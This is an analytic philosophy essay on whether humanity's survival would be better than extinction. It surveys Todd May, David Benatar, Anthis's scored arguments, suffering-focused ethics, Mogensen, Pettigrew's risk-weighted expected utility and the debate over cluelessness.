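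The Shakespeare example is weaker than it seems. Many people would refuse to kill one innocent person to save five others, but they don't think five lives are worth less than one. They are following a rule against killing, which could also explain why they wouldn't kill for *Hamlet*. The Louvre example avoids this problem because the rescuers only choose what to save. But both examples weigh lives against works of art, and the essay leaves out the happiness of future people, the largest consideration on the longtermists' side.

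In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his book *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), Todd May puts happiness first among the things humans contribute, and thinks most people's happiness outweighs their unhappiness. He still expects that animal suffering would "radically decrease" if humans died out.

Rough arithmetic shows how much animals must matter for May to be right. The 23 billion land animals on factory farms come to nearly three per human. If only these animals and humans counted, and the average human life were good, the animals' misery would cancel out human happiness if each animal's misery were a little over a third as great as one person's happiness. If the roughly 13 farmed fish per person are just as miserable, about a sixteenth would be enough. So May could be right even if animals matter less than people, but a fish or a chicken has to matter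 a good deal more than most shoppers assume. His forecast about animal suffering also depends on how wild animals would fare without humans, which is a separate dispute.

(One of May's own figures is badly off. He counts 32 million cows slaughtered a year in the United States and has each American eating one a year, or 65 in a lifetime. Shared among roughly 335 million people, 32 million cows come to about a tenth of a cow each, or six in a lifetime. His figure of 1,560 chickens is consistent with the total he gives.)

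May does not ask anyone alive to die, because, as he wrote in 2018, living people have much to lose, while people who never exist lose nothing. He also considers the alternative of a much smaller human population. But according to Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of his book *Should We Go Extinct?*, he thinks scattered communities would eventually find one another and grow back to today's numbers.

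May's book leaves open the question in its title, whether humans should go extinct. The philosopher Ian James Kidd, in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, reads the answer as yes if humans carry on as they are and no if they manage to live more fairly and sustainably. May wants fewer factory farms, with help for poor people who depend on cheap meat, and slower population growth through better education and employment for women. He thinks that asking whether humanity should exist at all makes these reforms more urgent.

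*Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018), an early reply to the essay, suggested that humans simply stop destroying the world. This disputes May's forecast but not his description of the present. Animal slaughter has kept rising since he made the forecast, as he predicted, but a few years of data are weak evidence about the next thousand years.

### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar is best known for the claim that coming into existence harms the person who comes into existence. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues separately from the harm that new people do to others. (Anti-natalism is the view that having children is wrong.) The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out in three steps:

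1. If a species does enormous harm to others and will probably go on doing so, we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of it.
2. Humans are such a species.
3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty is one that holds unless there is good reason to act otherwise. Benatar supports the first step by imagining people who breed a species of animal as destructive as humans are. Nearly everyone would condemn them. The duty is only to refrain from having children oneself, so it doesn't permit anyone to kill members of a dangerous species or stop them from breeding.

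For the second step, he cites the genocides of the twentieth century, people's readiness to conform and obey even when others get hurt, and the damage humans do to the environment. He estimates that humans kill more than 63 billion land animals and about 104 billion aquatic animals each year, and that the average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. His figure for land animals is out of date by about 40% compared with the latest FAO total. His environmental evidence also includes a claim about exponential population growth, which holds up less well because the growth rate is falling.

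Critics can reply that people also do a great deal of good, which may often override the duty not to have children. Benatar thinks this is very hard to show, because the good would have to outweigh the harm to other people, billions of animals and the environment. He also doubts that saving two lives makes up for one violent murder. He allows that a particular child might do enough good to justify being born, but doubts that prospective parents could know this.

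Benatar also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because these people would not exist if everyone obeyed the duty. But future farmed animals would not exist either, since people breed them, so the same rule excludes their suffering and with it much of the evidence for the second step. He can count the suffering and ignore the happiness only if preventing a bad life is good while failing to create a happy one is no loss. He believes this, but anyone who holds the total view rejects it and must weigh the harms in the misanthropic argument against all the happiness that future people might have.

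The argument also concerns births under present conditions. Someone who expects factory farming to end could agree that new people now do more harm than good and still want humanity to survive, because later generations might do better. If everyone at once obeyed the duty not to have children, there would be no later generations. The last people alive would probably have hard lives, but Benatar thinks that harm is much smaller than the harm of humanity continuing.

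### Blame and welfare

Benatar's premises mention only harm, but much of his evidence, such as genocide and torture, is evidence of wickedness. The positive-future premise depends on whether the world would contain more welfare without humans, which is a separate question from whether humans are to blame. Even if humans are guilty of everything on Benatar's list, they could still be the only species able to relieve the suffering of wild animals. They could also do immense harm without being at fault, for instance by creating billions of digital workers who suffered in ways nobody could detect.

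In 2018, May set aside the question of whether humans deserve to die out. Kidd notes that in the book, May suggests that extinction could be "a proper retribution". It would be a strange punishment, because if people stopped having children, those never born would not suffer any penalty, and a sudden catastrophe would kill infants along with the owners of factory farms.

Kidd uses "misanthropy" in a philosophical sense, to mean a critical verdict on humankind's collective moral condition, which need not involve hating anyone. He draws on David Cooper's book *Animals and Misanthropy*, which shows how deeply rooted failings such as greed, hatred and mindlessness are in human life. Cooper doesn't need to add up human and animal happiness, because needless cruelty is wrong whatever the totals are. He also rejects calls for voluntary extinction as nihilistic and unrealistic. Cooper's verdict on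 humanity is about as harsh as Benatar's, but it is not a judgment about whether a future with humans would be better or worse than one without them.

Humanity's guilt can even be a reason for it to survive. Kidd asks whether humans should stay to repair some of the damage they have done, though he observes that they have been more eager to cause damage than to repair it.

Whether people are to blame matters to the forecast, because how they act when they know better is evidence of how they will act later. If factory farms existed only because shoppers didn't know what happened in them, informing people might close the farms, but it will achieve much less if people already know and choose to ignore it. Kidd points out that only creatures capable of self-reflection and guilt can knowingly ignore something like this. Reform movements rely on the same capacities that make humans blameworthy,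 so humans could also change.

### Anthis's list of arguments

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Anthis set out to estimate the expected value of humanity surviving and then settling space. He thought earlier writers, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz, had considered only a few of the relevant arguments. He listed 23, of which six favour a positive value, six favour a negative one and eleven could favour either. Several form pairs in which optimists and pessimists appeal to the same facts.

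The first pair of considerations is historical progress and historical harms. Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined since the Enlightenment, and people's stated values have improved. Optimists find abolition the most encouraging example. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, even though merchants and planters were still profiting from them.

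Anthis doesn't deny the progress, but most of it has benefited a narrow range of beings, so it may be weak evidence of how humans will treat very different ones. Some of it also happened for reasons that were not moral, since extending rights can enlarge the supply of labour. Greater wealth has not clearly made people happier either. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, reported happiness has hardly changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. If the values of one period become fixed, perhaps through advanced AI, progress could stop.

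The history of harm to humans and animals counts against trusting humanity with the future. May argues that the suffering humans inflict on other animals has grown over time, contrary to the hopeful account of writers such as Steven Pinker. The figures on farming support him. The abolition of slavery therefore shows that a society can give up a profitable cruelty, but not that cruelty as a whole is declining.

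Anthis's second pair of arguments concerns intent. The optimistic one, which is the core of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case, is that powerful agents will want good things more than bad ones. Factory farming fits this argument awkwardly, since chickens suffer even though few people want them to. Anthis lists factory farming as evidence on both sides, adding that the suffering is arguably intentional because humans could stop it and choose not to.

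Optimists can answer that it doesn't matter whether we call the harm intentional. If the suffering is a by-product of the desire for cheap meat, a cheaper, animal-free way of making meat would end it even if nobody became kinder. Anthis more or less accepts this for farming, and says new technology will arguably end factory farming. So far, technology has mostly helped factory farming grow, by making it possible to raise chickens cheaply in enormous numbers.

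He is more worried about projects that better technology might not make harmless. His examples include safaris and war games, labour in distant parts of the galaxy, scientific experiments, revenge, punishment, threats and sadism. The by-product reply still works for some of these, because someone who wants a mine dug would presumably be just as happy with a machine that feels nothing. It fails for revenge and sadism, because people with those motives want the victim to suffer. Those motives are rarer than the desire for cheap goods, but nobody knows how much of the future they would shape.

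The third pair concerns whether the beings who can suffer will have power. Anthis calls a being a moral patient if its life can have positive or negative value, and an agent if it can protect its own interests, for example by leaving a bad situation. If most future moral patients are also agents, they can look after themselves, and others will have reasons to trade and cooperate with them. People who build digital workers might also find the capacity to suffer useless and leave it out.

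On the pessimistic view, most future moral patients will be small, strange minds without political power. Like farmed animals today, they would have nothing to offer in a bargain, especially if someone else had created them and controlled them from the start.

Of the three pairs, this one gives the sceptics their strongest argument. Abolition helps the optimists least here, because enslaved people rebelled, escaped and published accounts of their lives, and a hen can do none of this. Children are a better precedent, because they have never had the vote and most countries now restrict child labour. But every legislator was once a child, and many have children of their own, so they can imagine a child's position more easily than a chicken's. Progress has been most impressive where the victims could push back or where people with power could easily imagine being in their place, and digital minds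 may meet neither condition.

### What the scores can show

Anthis scored each argument, positive if it was evidence for a good future and negative if for a bad one. He then combined the scores in several ways, using his own numbers and other people's. The total was highly negative around 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time and almost never highly positive.

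These figures record how often a method of adding up the scores gave each verdict, so the 70% is not the probability that the future will be bad. The method can matter more than the judgements. Suppose someone scores one argument at +6 and three others at −3 each. Simple addition gives −3. But if the scores are on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means ten times as much weight, the first argument has a weight of a million against a thousand for each of the others, and the total is strongly positive.

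The total also depends on how the arguments are divided. Splitting one pessimistic argument into two and giving each half the full score makes the total more negative without any new evidence. Anthis was aware of this and divided overlapping evidence among the arguments according to roughly where he thought it fit. He advised readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

The scores are still useful because they make one well-informed person's judgements explicit, so a critic can change a number and see how the total changes, which is difficult with an ordinary essay. They also show that Anthis's pessimism is mild, since some of his methods give a total above zero and others a total below it. But they are not independent evidence about the future. Anthis had worked for years where animal advocacy and longtermism overlap, which may have influenced his scores. He suspected, for his part,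 that longtermists lean towards optimism because extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about.

He concluded only that the expected value of the future is not highly positive. He thought this was enough to change priorities, because work to prevent extinction competes with work to improve the quality of the future, and because an estimate close to zero, based on such speculative evidence, should perhaps be treated as zero.

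Some longtermists reply that uncertainty is a reason to keep humanity going, since our descendants can learn more and then decide what to do. Anthis objected that this assumes they will decide well, which the sceptics doubt. A civilisation spread across many star systems would also have no easy way to end itself if it concluded that it should. But he granted that surviving civilisations can turn out in more ways than extinct ones, and counted this as some reason to prevent extinction.

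## Views that give extra weight to suffering or to the worst outcomes

Anthis and the optimists he criticised disagree mainly about what the future will contain. But even with a complete and accurate forecast of happiness and suffering, they could disagree about whether humanity should survive. In *Summary*, a short guide to a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Southan separates the measurement question of how much happiness and suffering there will be from the philosophical question of how to weigh one against the other.

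Suppose the forecast is 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and extinction is worth zero. If happiness and suffering count equally, this future is worth 95 − 5 = +90. If suffering counts ten times as much, the future is worth 95 − 50 = +45, which is still better than extinction. At a weight of 19 it is worth zero, and at any higher weight it is worse than extinction. The threshold is the ratio of happiness to suffering, so a forecast of 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering would turn negative at any weight above four.

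(It is hard to say what makes a unit of suffering the same size as a unit of happiness. If the test is which trades people would accept in their own lives, someone who would refuse any amount of pleasure in return for an hour of torture may put far more than 5 units of suffering into the forecast, and need no extra weight to reach a negative total.)

### Giving suffering priority

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. If that weight is a finite number, enough happiness can always make up for the suffering, but if the priority is absolute, no amount can. The best-known absolute view is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the only aim of morality is to minimise suffering. On some intermediate views, happiness can make up for suffering milder than a certain threshold, but not for anything worse. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*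 (2023), from the Center for Reducing Suffering, discusses thresholds that lie somewhere between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering.

One argument for absolute priority is that happiness, as most people think of it, doesn't exist. Knutsson (2017), in a draft later published as *The world destruction argument* (2019), reports that he has never detected an experience of his own that was better than neutral. He mainly felt relief at his major accomplishments, and he would call a spa visit pleasant only in comparison with the discomforts of other days. Lukas Gloor defends a similar view called tranquilism, which holds that people who don't crave any change in their experience are as well off as they can be at that moment. Vinding argues that many of the good things people accept suffering for are valuable because they relieve or prevent other suffering, so people may wrongly conclude that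 the good outweighs the bad.

This is unlikely to persuade people whose experience seems different. Knutsson thinks they label their experiences differently, and he doesn't claim they are mistaken. He is unsure what more anyone could say.

Other arguments start from cases that the total view handles badly. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described one that he called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He compared a world of very happy people who never suffer with a world where a larger population lives in torment and a vast number of other people have lives barely worth living. On the total view, the second world is better if it has enough of these barely good lives. A graded weight doesn't prevent this. If suffering counts 19 times as much as happiness, the second world needs at most 19 times as many barely good lives to be better. The 2021 critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered this a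 reason to make the priority absolute, at least for extreme suffering.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a form of absolute priority from two premises that he expects many people to find plausible:

1. Adding happy lives to the world, however many and however good, makes it worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them. This holds even if those lives are only just not worth living.
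2. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand lives just below the line. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand lives just below the line, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts premise 2, and so does the same argument with any other number in place of a thousand. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of lives just below the line. By premise 1, enough lives just below the line can outweigh any population of happy people. A single tortured life is worse than all of those lives, so it outweighs the happy people too.

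Some readers find this conclusion plausible in itself because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to the wrong that the citizens do to the child. When he instead imagines a child suffering in a distant country, and supposes that rescuing the child would happen to ruin the city, he no longer feels that the city's happiness fails to outweigh the suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst suffering, and that ruining a city may be bad in itself, so a fairer test would be whether to create the city and the child from nothing. The first objection matters more, because a defender of the threshold can set it well beyond anything in the story.

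Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it appears to make extinction desirable, because somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life that bad. A defender could reply that the threshold is so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. Someone could also deny that we can always rank two populations, which leaves a weaker conclusion that it takes ten billion tortured lives, rather than one, to outweigh everything else. But weakening the conclusion this way doesn't help much. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, and if each had a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a tortured life, we should expect ten billion such lives.

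Avoiding the conclusion altogether requires rejecting one of the two premises. Rejecting premise 2 most naturally means accepting that enough lives just below the line would be worse than ten billion lives of torture, which people who hold the total view already accept. Rejecting premise 1 means holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Mogensen describes one such theory, which gives each life two scores, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. In its simplest form, the second score matters only when the first is tied. A good human life might score (1, 0) and a broiler chicken's (0, −1). One such human and a billion such chickens add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which still ranks above an empty world at (0, 0).

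That would be convenient for optimists, because most animals with arguably bad lives die young and may be barely conscious. Mogensen also cites F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who assessed farm animal welfare and judged that broiler chickens in the United States have, on average, lives worth living. He knows many people who find this very hard to believe. But if Norwood and Lusk are wrong, he expects they are not far wrong, so the chickens' lives might be only just short of being worth living. The theory is less reassuring about beings whose lives go badly in deeply important ways, as a tortured person's surely would.

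### When happy lives add nothing

Many people believe that we have no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but have a strong reason not to have a child who would live in agony. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Applied to the whole future, it implies that creating happy beings adds no value, while creating miserable ones makes the future worse.

On this view, the future's value depends on how the suffering is spread. If a hundred future people share the 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering equally, they all have lives well worth living, and the future is worth zero. If 95 of them have only happiness and the other five have only suffering, it is worth −5. A negative utilitarian would value both futures at −5, and someone who holds the total view would value both at +90. Benatar, who sees no loss in failing to create happiness, would agree with the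 negative utilitarian about the evenly shared future.

Under the asymmetry, if only the welfare of people not yet born counted, survival could never be worth more than zero. It would surely be worth less, because some of the trillions of lives to come will be miserable. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore needs another reason to want humanity to survive, such as the interests of people already alive or the suffering that humans might prevent elsewhere.

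The asymmetry is hard to reconcile with how most people would choose between happy lives. Suppose a couple can have no child, a fairly happy child now, or a different and very happy child later. Most people would prefer the very happy child, but if having either child would make the world neither better nor worse than having none, it is hard to see how one choice could be better than the other. Defenders can deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", but then it is unclear how to add up the value of a future with trillions of lives. MacAskill and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell have questioned the asymmetry, and the Center for Reducing Suffering has published replies to both.

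For people who can't decide between these views, Rozendal (2019), in the master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, considers averaging the values that different theories assign to the future, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. In a very large future, theories on which value grows without limit dominate this average. The total view is one such theory, but some asymmetric views are too, and they can move the average in the opposite direction.

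The average also depends on how the theories' units compare. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to the total view and a 20% chance to a view on which suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness. For the future with 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, the total view gives +90. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, the other view gives 95 − 500 = −405, and the average is 72 − 81 = −9. If instead a unit of suffering is worth the same on both, the other view gives 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and the average is about +71. Neither theory settles which comparison is right, so this person can't use averaging to determine whether survival is good.

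### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally and thinks it is good to create happy people could still consider survival a bad gamble. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts, for the sake of argument, the longtermists' account of what is good, but denies that anyone has to choose the option with the highest expected value.

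He imagines a birdwatcher named Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first.

To allow for choices like this, Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. A person starts from the worst outcome, which is the least they can get, and adds each possible improvement on it. In ordinary expected value, they would multiply each improvement by the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces p with R(p), where R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one:

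risk-weighted value = worst + R(p) × (best − worst)

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might instead have R(p) = p², which shrinks every probability except 0 and 1.

Suppose that survival brings +100 with probability 0.7 and −100 with probability 0.3, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 70 − 30 = +40. With R(p) = p², the 0.7 counts as 0.49, and survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is slightly better. The numbers come from *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024), which criticises Pettigrew's argument. A risk-averse person who uses this R would choose survival only if the good outcome had a chance above about 71%, compared with 50% for someone who goes by expected value.

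Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, two of which last a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time. The unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

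A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which peacefully raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund adds an expected billion or so years of very happy life. But with R(p) = p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice. This is a moderate level of risk aversion. With it, Sheila would value an even chance of 100 birds about as much as 35 for certain.

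The reversal happens because this function greatly reduces the weight given to small chances of good outcomes. The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely.

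So the result depends on how unlikely Pettigrew made the long, happy future. If its chance were 50% and the miserable future's were 0.5%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely, but the weights would be about 35% and 0.75%, and preventing extinction would clearly be better. An optimist who expects a long future to be likely and good can be as risk-averse as Sheila and still want humanity to survive.

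Pettigrew's result held for any initial probability of extinction, and he argued that counting animals and digital minds would leave it unchanged or strengthen it. Counting art and science as good in themselves could overturn the result. At an exponent of 1.5, the model favors the Happy Future Fund if art and science make the long, happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, but at 1.6 even making it eight times as valuable is not enough.

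A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, Pettigrew's forum post about the argument, pointed out that Sheila may simply expect to regret a day without birds, and ordinary expected utility theory can take that regret into account. Pettigrew's paper also cites choices studied by the economist Maurice Allais, which no assignment of utilities to the stated outcomes can explain. Regret might explain some of those choices too, if it counts as part of the outcome.

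Pettigrew also considered a more radical conclusion, that even people who don't mind risk should hasten extinction. He thinks anyone making a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the most risk-averse among them. In his example, eight climbers share a rope and their leader can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. She knows five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back. Most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, so anyone choosing on their behalf may have to be risk-averse.

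Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. On their account, a surgeon may also perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. They add that our choices affect which future people exist, and so which attitudes to risk there will be. Suppose a child born now would have a risky life and grow up cautious, while a different child born later would have a safe life and grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parents have, that child's attitude would favour the other choice. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also doubts that the reasoning about individuals extends to future populations, because there is no known way to combine people's attitudes that respects them properly and still works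 when a choice affects who will exist.

Even a very risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against possible causes of a miserable long future, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Any given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that extinction could happen voluntarily, and expect realistic attempts to cause it, such as wars, to make a miserable future more likely.

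They found a stranger problem with the theory itself. Suppose a civilisation on another planet would face the same 70–30 gamble, and humanity can either die out now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of preventing that civilisation from emerging. Someone who rejects the gamble on both planets ought to prefer waiting. But with R(p) = p², dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, because adding the chance of a middling outcome reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

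Pettigrew admits he doesn't know what to conclude from his argument. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' theory of value or their focus on consequences. He hopes it will make people think more carefully about risk in moral decisions, but doesn't want it to change where they donate.

### The world-destruction objection

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would favour destroying the world. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem for his own moral theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart raised it against negative utilitarianism in 1958. If the only aim is to minimise suffering, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, even in a paradise where the only future suffering would be one person's mild headache.

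Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has a parallel problem. Suppose everyone in a world with 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering could be killed and replaced with beings who would have 200 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. A classical utilitarian should approve, because the total rises from +90 to +150. A negative utilitarian would reject the replacement, because suffering would increase tenfold. Classical utilitarians would even have to approve of killing the inhabitants of a paradise to make room for slightly happier ones. If the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness, they should also approve of killing everyone without replacing them.

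Knutsson concludes that this objection is no reason to choose classical over negative utilitarianism. He finds the classical version more objectionable. Killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, seems to him one of the more defensible kinds of killing, but making room for happier beings doesn't seem to him to justify killing.

Classical utilitarians can answer that their theory recommends killing everyone only in unusual circumstances, while negative utilitarianism recommends it in almost any world that contains suffering, including ours. Knutsson considers this answer too vague because nobody has explained how to count the possible circumstances. He also lists practical reasons for a negative utilitarian not to try to kill everyone. He cites Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, on the value of compromising with people who have other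 goals. Human extinction might also lead to more suffering, among wild animals or in whatever civilisation replaced ours. These are good reasons, but they depend on facts that could change, and people who make the objection want a theory that rules out such killing in principle.

Critics have also replied that negative utilitarianism is further from what everyone else values, because it treats no part of anyone's life as good, even if the person living it disagrees. That makes conflict with others more likely, and gives its supporters a stronger reason to reassure people by not seeking unaccountable power. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections apply to both negative and classical utilitarianism, but offers new counterexamples that he thinks apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*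 claims that classical utilitarianism faces similar counterexamples, and that they are worse.

Knutsson's parallel works only against people who accept classical utilitarianism or something close to it. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can reject both theories' recommendations. But they could also accept Mogensen's conclusion about tortured lives and think an empty world would be better, while insisting that nobody may kill to bring it about. The world-destruction objection is therefore much weaker as an argument that survival would be better than extinction than as an argument about what people may do.

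The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that the manner of extinction matters, since humanity could die out without murder or violated rights if everyone freely chose not to have children. It also points out that even giving absolute priority to extreme suffering doesn't settle whether extinction would be good. If humanity were about to abolish suffering in all sentient life, its extinction could be a disaster by that standard.

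## The view that we cannot tell whether the future is good

Optimists and pessimists about human survival both claim to know roughly how the good and bad in the far future will balance out. Others think nobody has grounds for either claim. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no good grounds for saying whether an action's total effects are good or bad. If we are clueless about survival, someone who prevents extinction may have done the greatest good in history or the greatest harm, and can't say which is more likely.

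### Even odds and no odds

"I can't tell whether the future will be good" can mean that the chance is 50%, as with a fair coin. It can also mean that the evidence doesn't support any particular number, including 50%. Philosophers often represent this second kind of uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach called imprecise probabilities.

Suppose the future will be worth either +100 or −100, and extinction is worth 0. If the two futures are equally likely, survival has an expected value of 0, so even a small extra benefit makes work against extinction worth doing. Preventing some smaller disasters, for example, might add 1. But if every probability of the good future from 30% to 70% is equally reasonable, the expected value of survival ranges from −40 to +40. The extra benefit shifts this range to −39 to +41, so we still cannot tell whether the work is worth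 doing.

When probabilities are imprecise, there may be no best guess to fall back on, because someone who says 55% could have said 45% with as much justification, and that would favor the opposite action. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the ends are vague too. The midpoint of 30% to 68% is just below one half, while the midpoint of 32% to 70% is just above it. A stricter rule, called maximality, counts one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. By that rule, survival in this example is neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor equally good.

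Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple from complex cases of the problem. In a simple case, helping a stranger across the road might change who is conceived that night and lead to a tyrant being born generations later, but not helping seems just as likely to do so. Greaves thinks we can reasonably treat such effects as cancelling out. In complex cases, there are real arguments on both sides, and they lack this symmetry. Human survival looks like a complex case. The kind motives that optimists expect of future people and the record of factory farming are different sorts of evidence, and they are very unlikely to balance exactly.

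### A model built on an even guess

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Nicholas Kruus defines a strong and a weak form of ignorance about the far future. In the strong form, we know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad thousands of years from now, so we should give both the same probability. In the weak form, we know something, but so little that our calculations should account for our ignorance.

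Kruus grants that welfare and morals have improved so far, but argues that nobody can project the trend into the long-term future. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political and economic forecasts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Some demographers advise against population forecasts beyond 30 years. Longtermists, by contrast, assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

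This evidence supports the weak form better than the strong one. Experts who can't predict an election ten years away may still be right that people will prefer being happy to being miserable. Kruus says that every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that powerful agents will aim at good things far more often than bad ones. Holding the strong form means giving their argument no weight, which is hard to justify even for someone who finds the argument shaky.

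To see what the strong form would mean for donors, Kruus took a published estimate of what it would cost to reduce biological risks. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had supposed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe this century by 1% of its current level. The cost of saving one year of life is then:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

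Here C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of such catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years that one catastrophe would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years, L is 10¹⁶. Five of the six estimates are then below $100 per life-year, which is Kruus's figure for the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

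If we guess that the far future is as likely to be bad as good, it adds nothing to the expected value, and only the eight billion people alive now count. At 50 years each, L falls to 4 × 10¹¹. The costs in Kruus's table then range from about $32 to $395,000 per life-year, and only the lowest estimate is still cheaper than the charities.

Those figures seem to leave out R. Restoring it makes each cost 100 times higher, so even the lowest is about $3,100 and the charities beat the health-systems project on all six estimates. This strengthens Kruus's result for the strong form but weakens another. He calculated that the project would again beat the charities on four of the six estimates if the chance of a good future were 50.1% rather than 50%. With R restored, it would beat them on only one. If each future were either wholly good or wholly bad, the project would need about a 66% chance of a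 good one to beat the charities on four.

The chance of a good future needed to give survival a particular expected value falls as the future gets larger. Kruus calculated the chance needed for an expected value of 10¹⁴ good lives, the most cautious figure used by Greaves and MacAskill. It is about 50.01% if 10¹⁸ people are still to come, and about 50.00000001% if 10²⁴ are. An even guess is therefore a weak reason to stop worrying about extinction, since almost any evidence of a better than even chance would overturn it. Imprecise probabilities are a more serious obstacle to the case for preventing extinction, because a range from 30% to 70% still includes chances well below 50% after both ends rise by a millionth of a point.

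### Where the judgement comes from

Optimists will say that they do have evidence, and that on balance it favours survival. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that this conclusion depends on how they weigh the arguments. Two experts who know every argument about aliens, future values and the rest could weigh them differently, and so disagree about whether preventing extinction is good. Buhler calls these weighings judgement calls, meaning intuitions that nobody can support with further argument.

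Evolution may have shaped our beliefs about whether humanity's future will be good. If people who felt hopeful about it had more children, hopefulness could have spread whether or not it was accurate. Buhler's companion post, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, adds that evolution has never weeded out people who misjudge effects in the far future, so we have no reason to expect such judgements to be reliable. The arguments favour agnosticism rather than pessimism, because a reason to distrust a belief isn't a reason to hold the opposite one. Buhler called the first post preliminary and didn't claim its argument was strong.

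The argument that evolution favored hopeful ancestors is the weaker of the two. One commenter observed that pessimism could have been useful too, because it alerts people to danger. The commenter added that many people see no value in creating extra happy lives, which would be odd if evolution had strongly favored the opposite view. The other argument doesn't assume that evolution favored hope, only that it didn't prepare people to judge the distant future. Evolution didn't prepare people for quantum physics either, but physicists can correct their intuitions with experiments, and nobody can run an experiment on the next billion years.

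Richard Yetter Chappell objected that if justified beliefs can't rest on judgement calls, nobody is justified in believing that the external world exists. All reasoning starts from premises that reasoning didn't supply, and he thinks people may keep theirs if they still seem right on reflection. He considers the belief that it would be bad if everyone died a much safer starting point than any theory about where that belief came from. He also distinguishes cluelessness from uncertainty, since someone can think that the future might be wonderful or terrible and still be confident that it is good on average.

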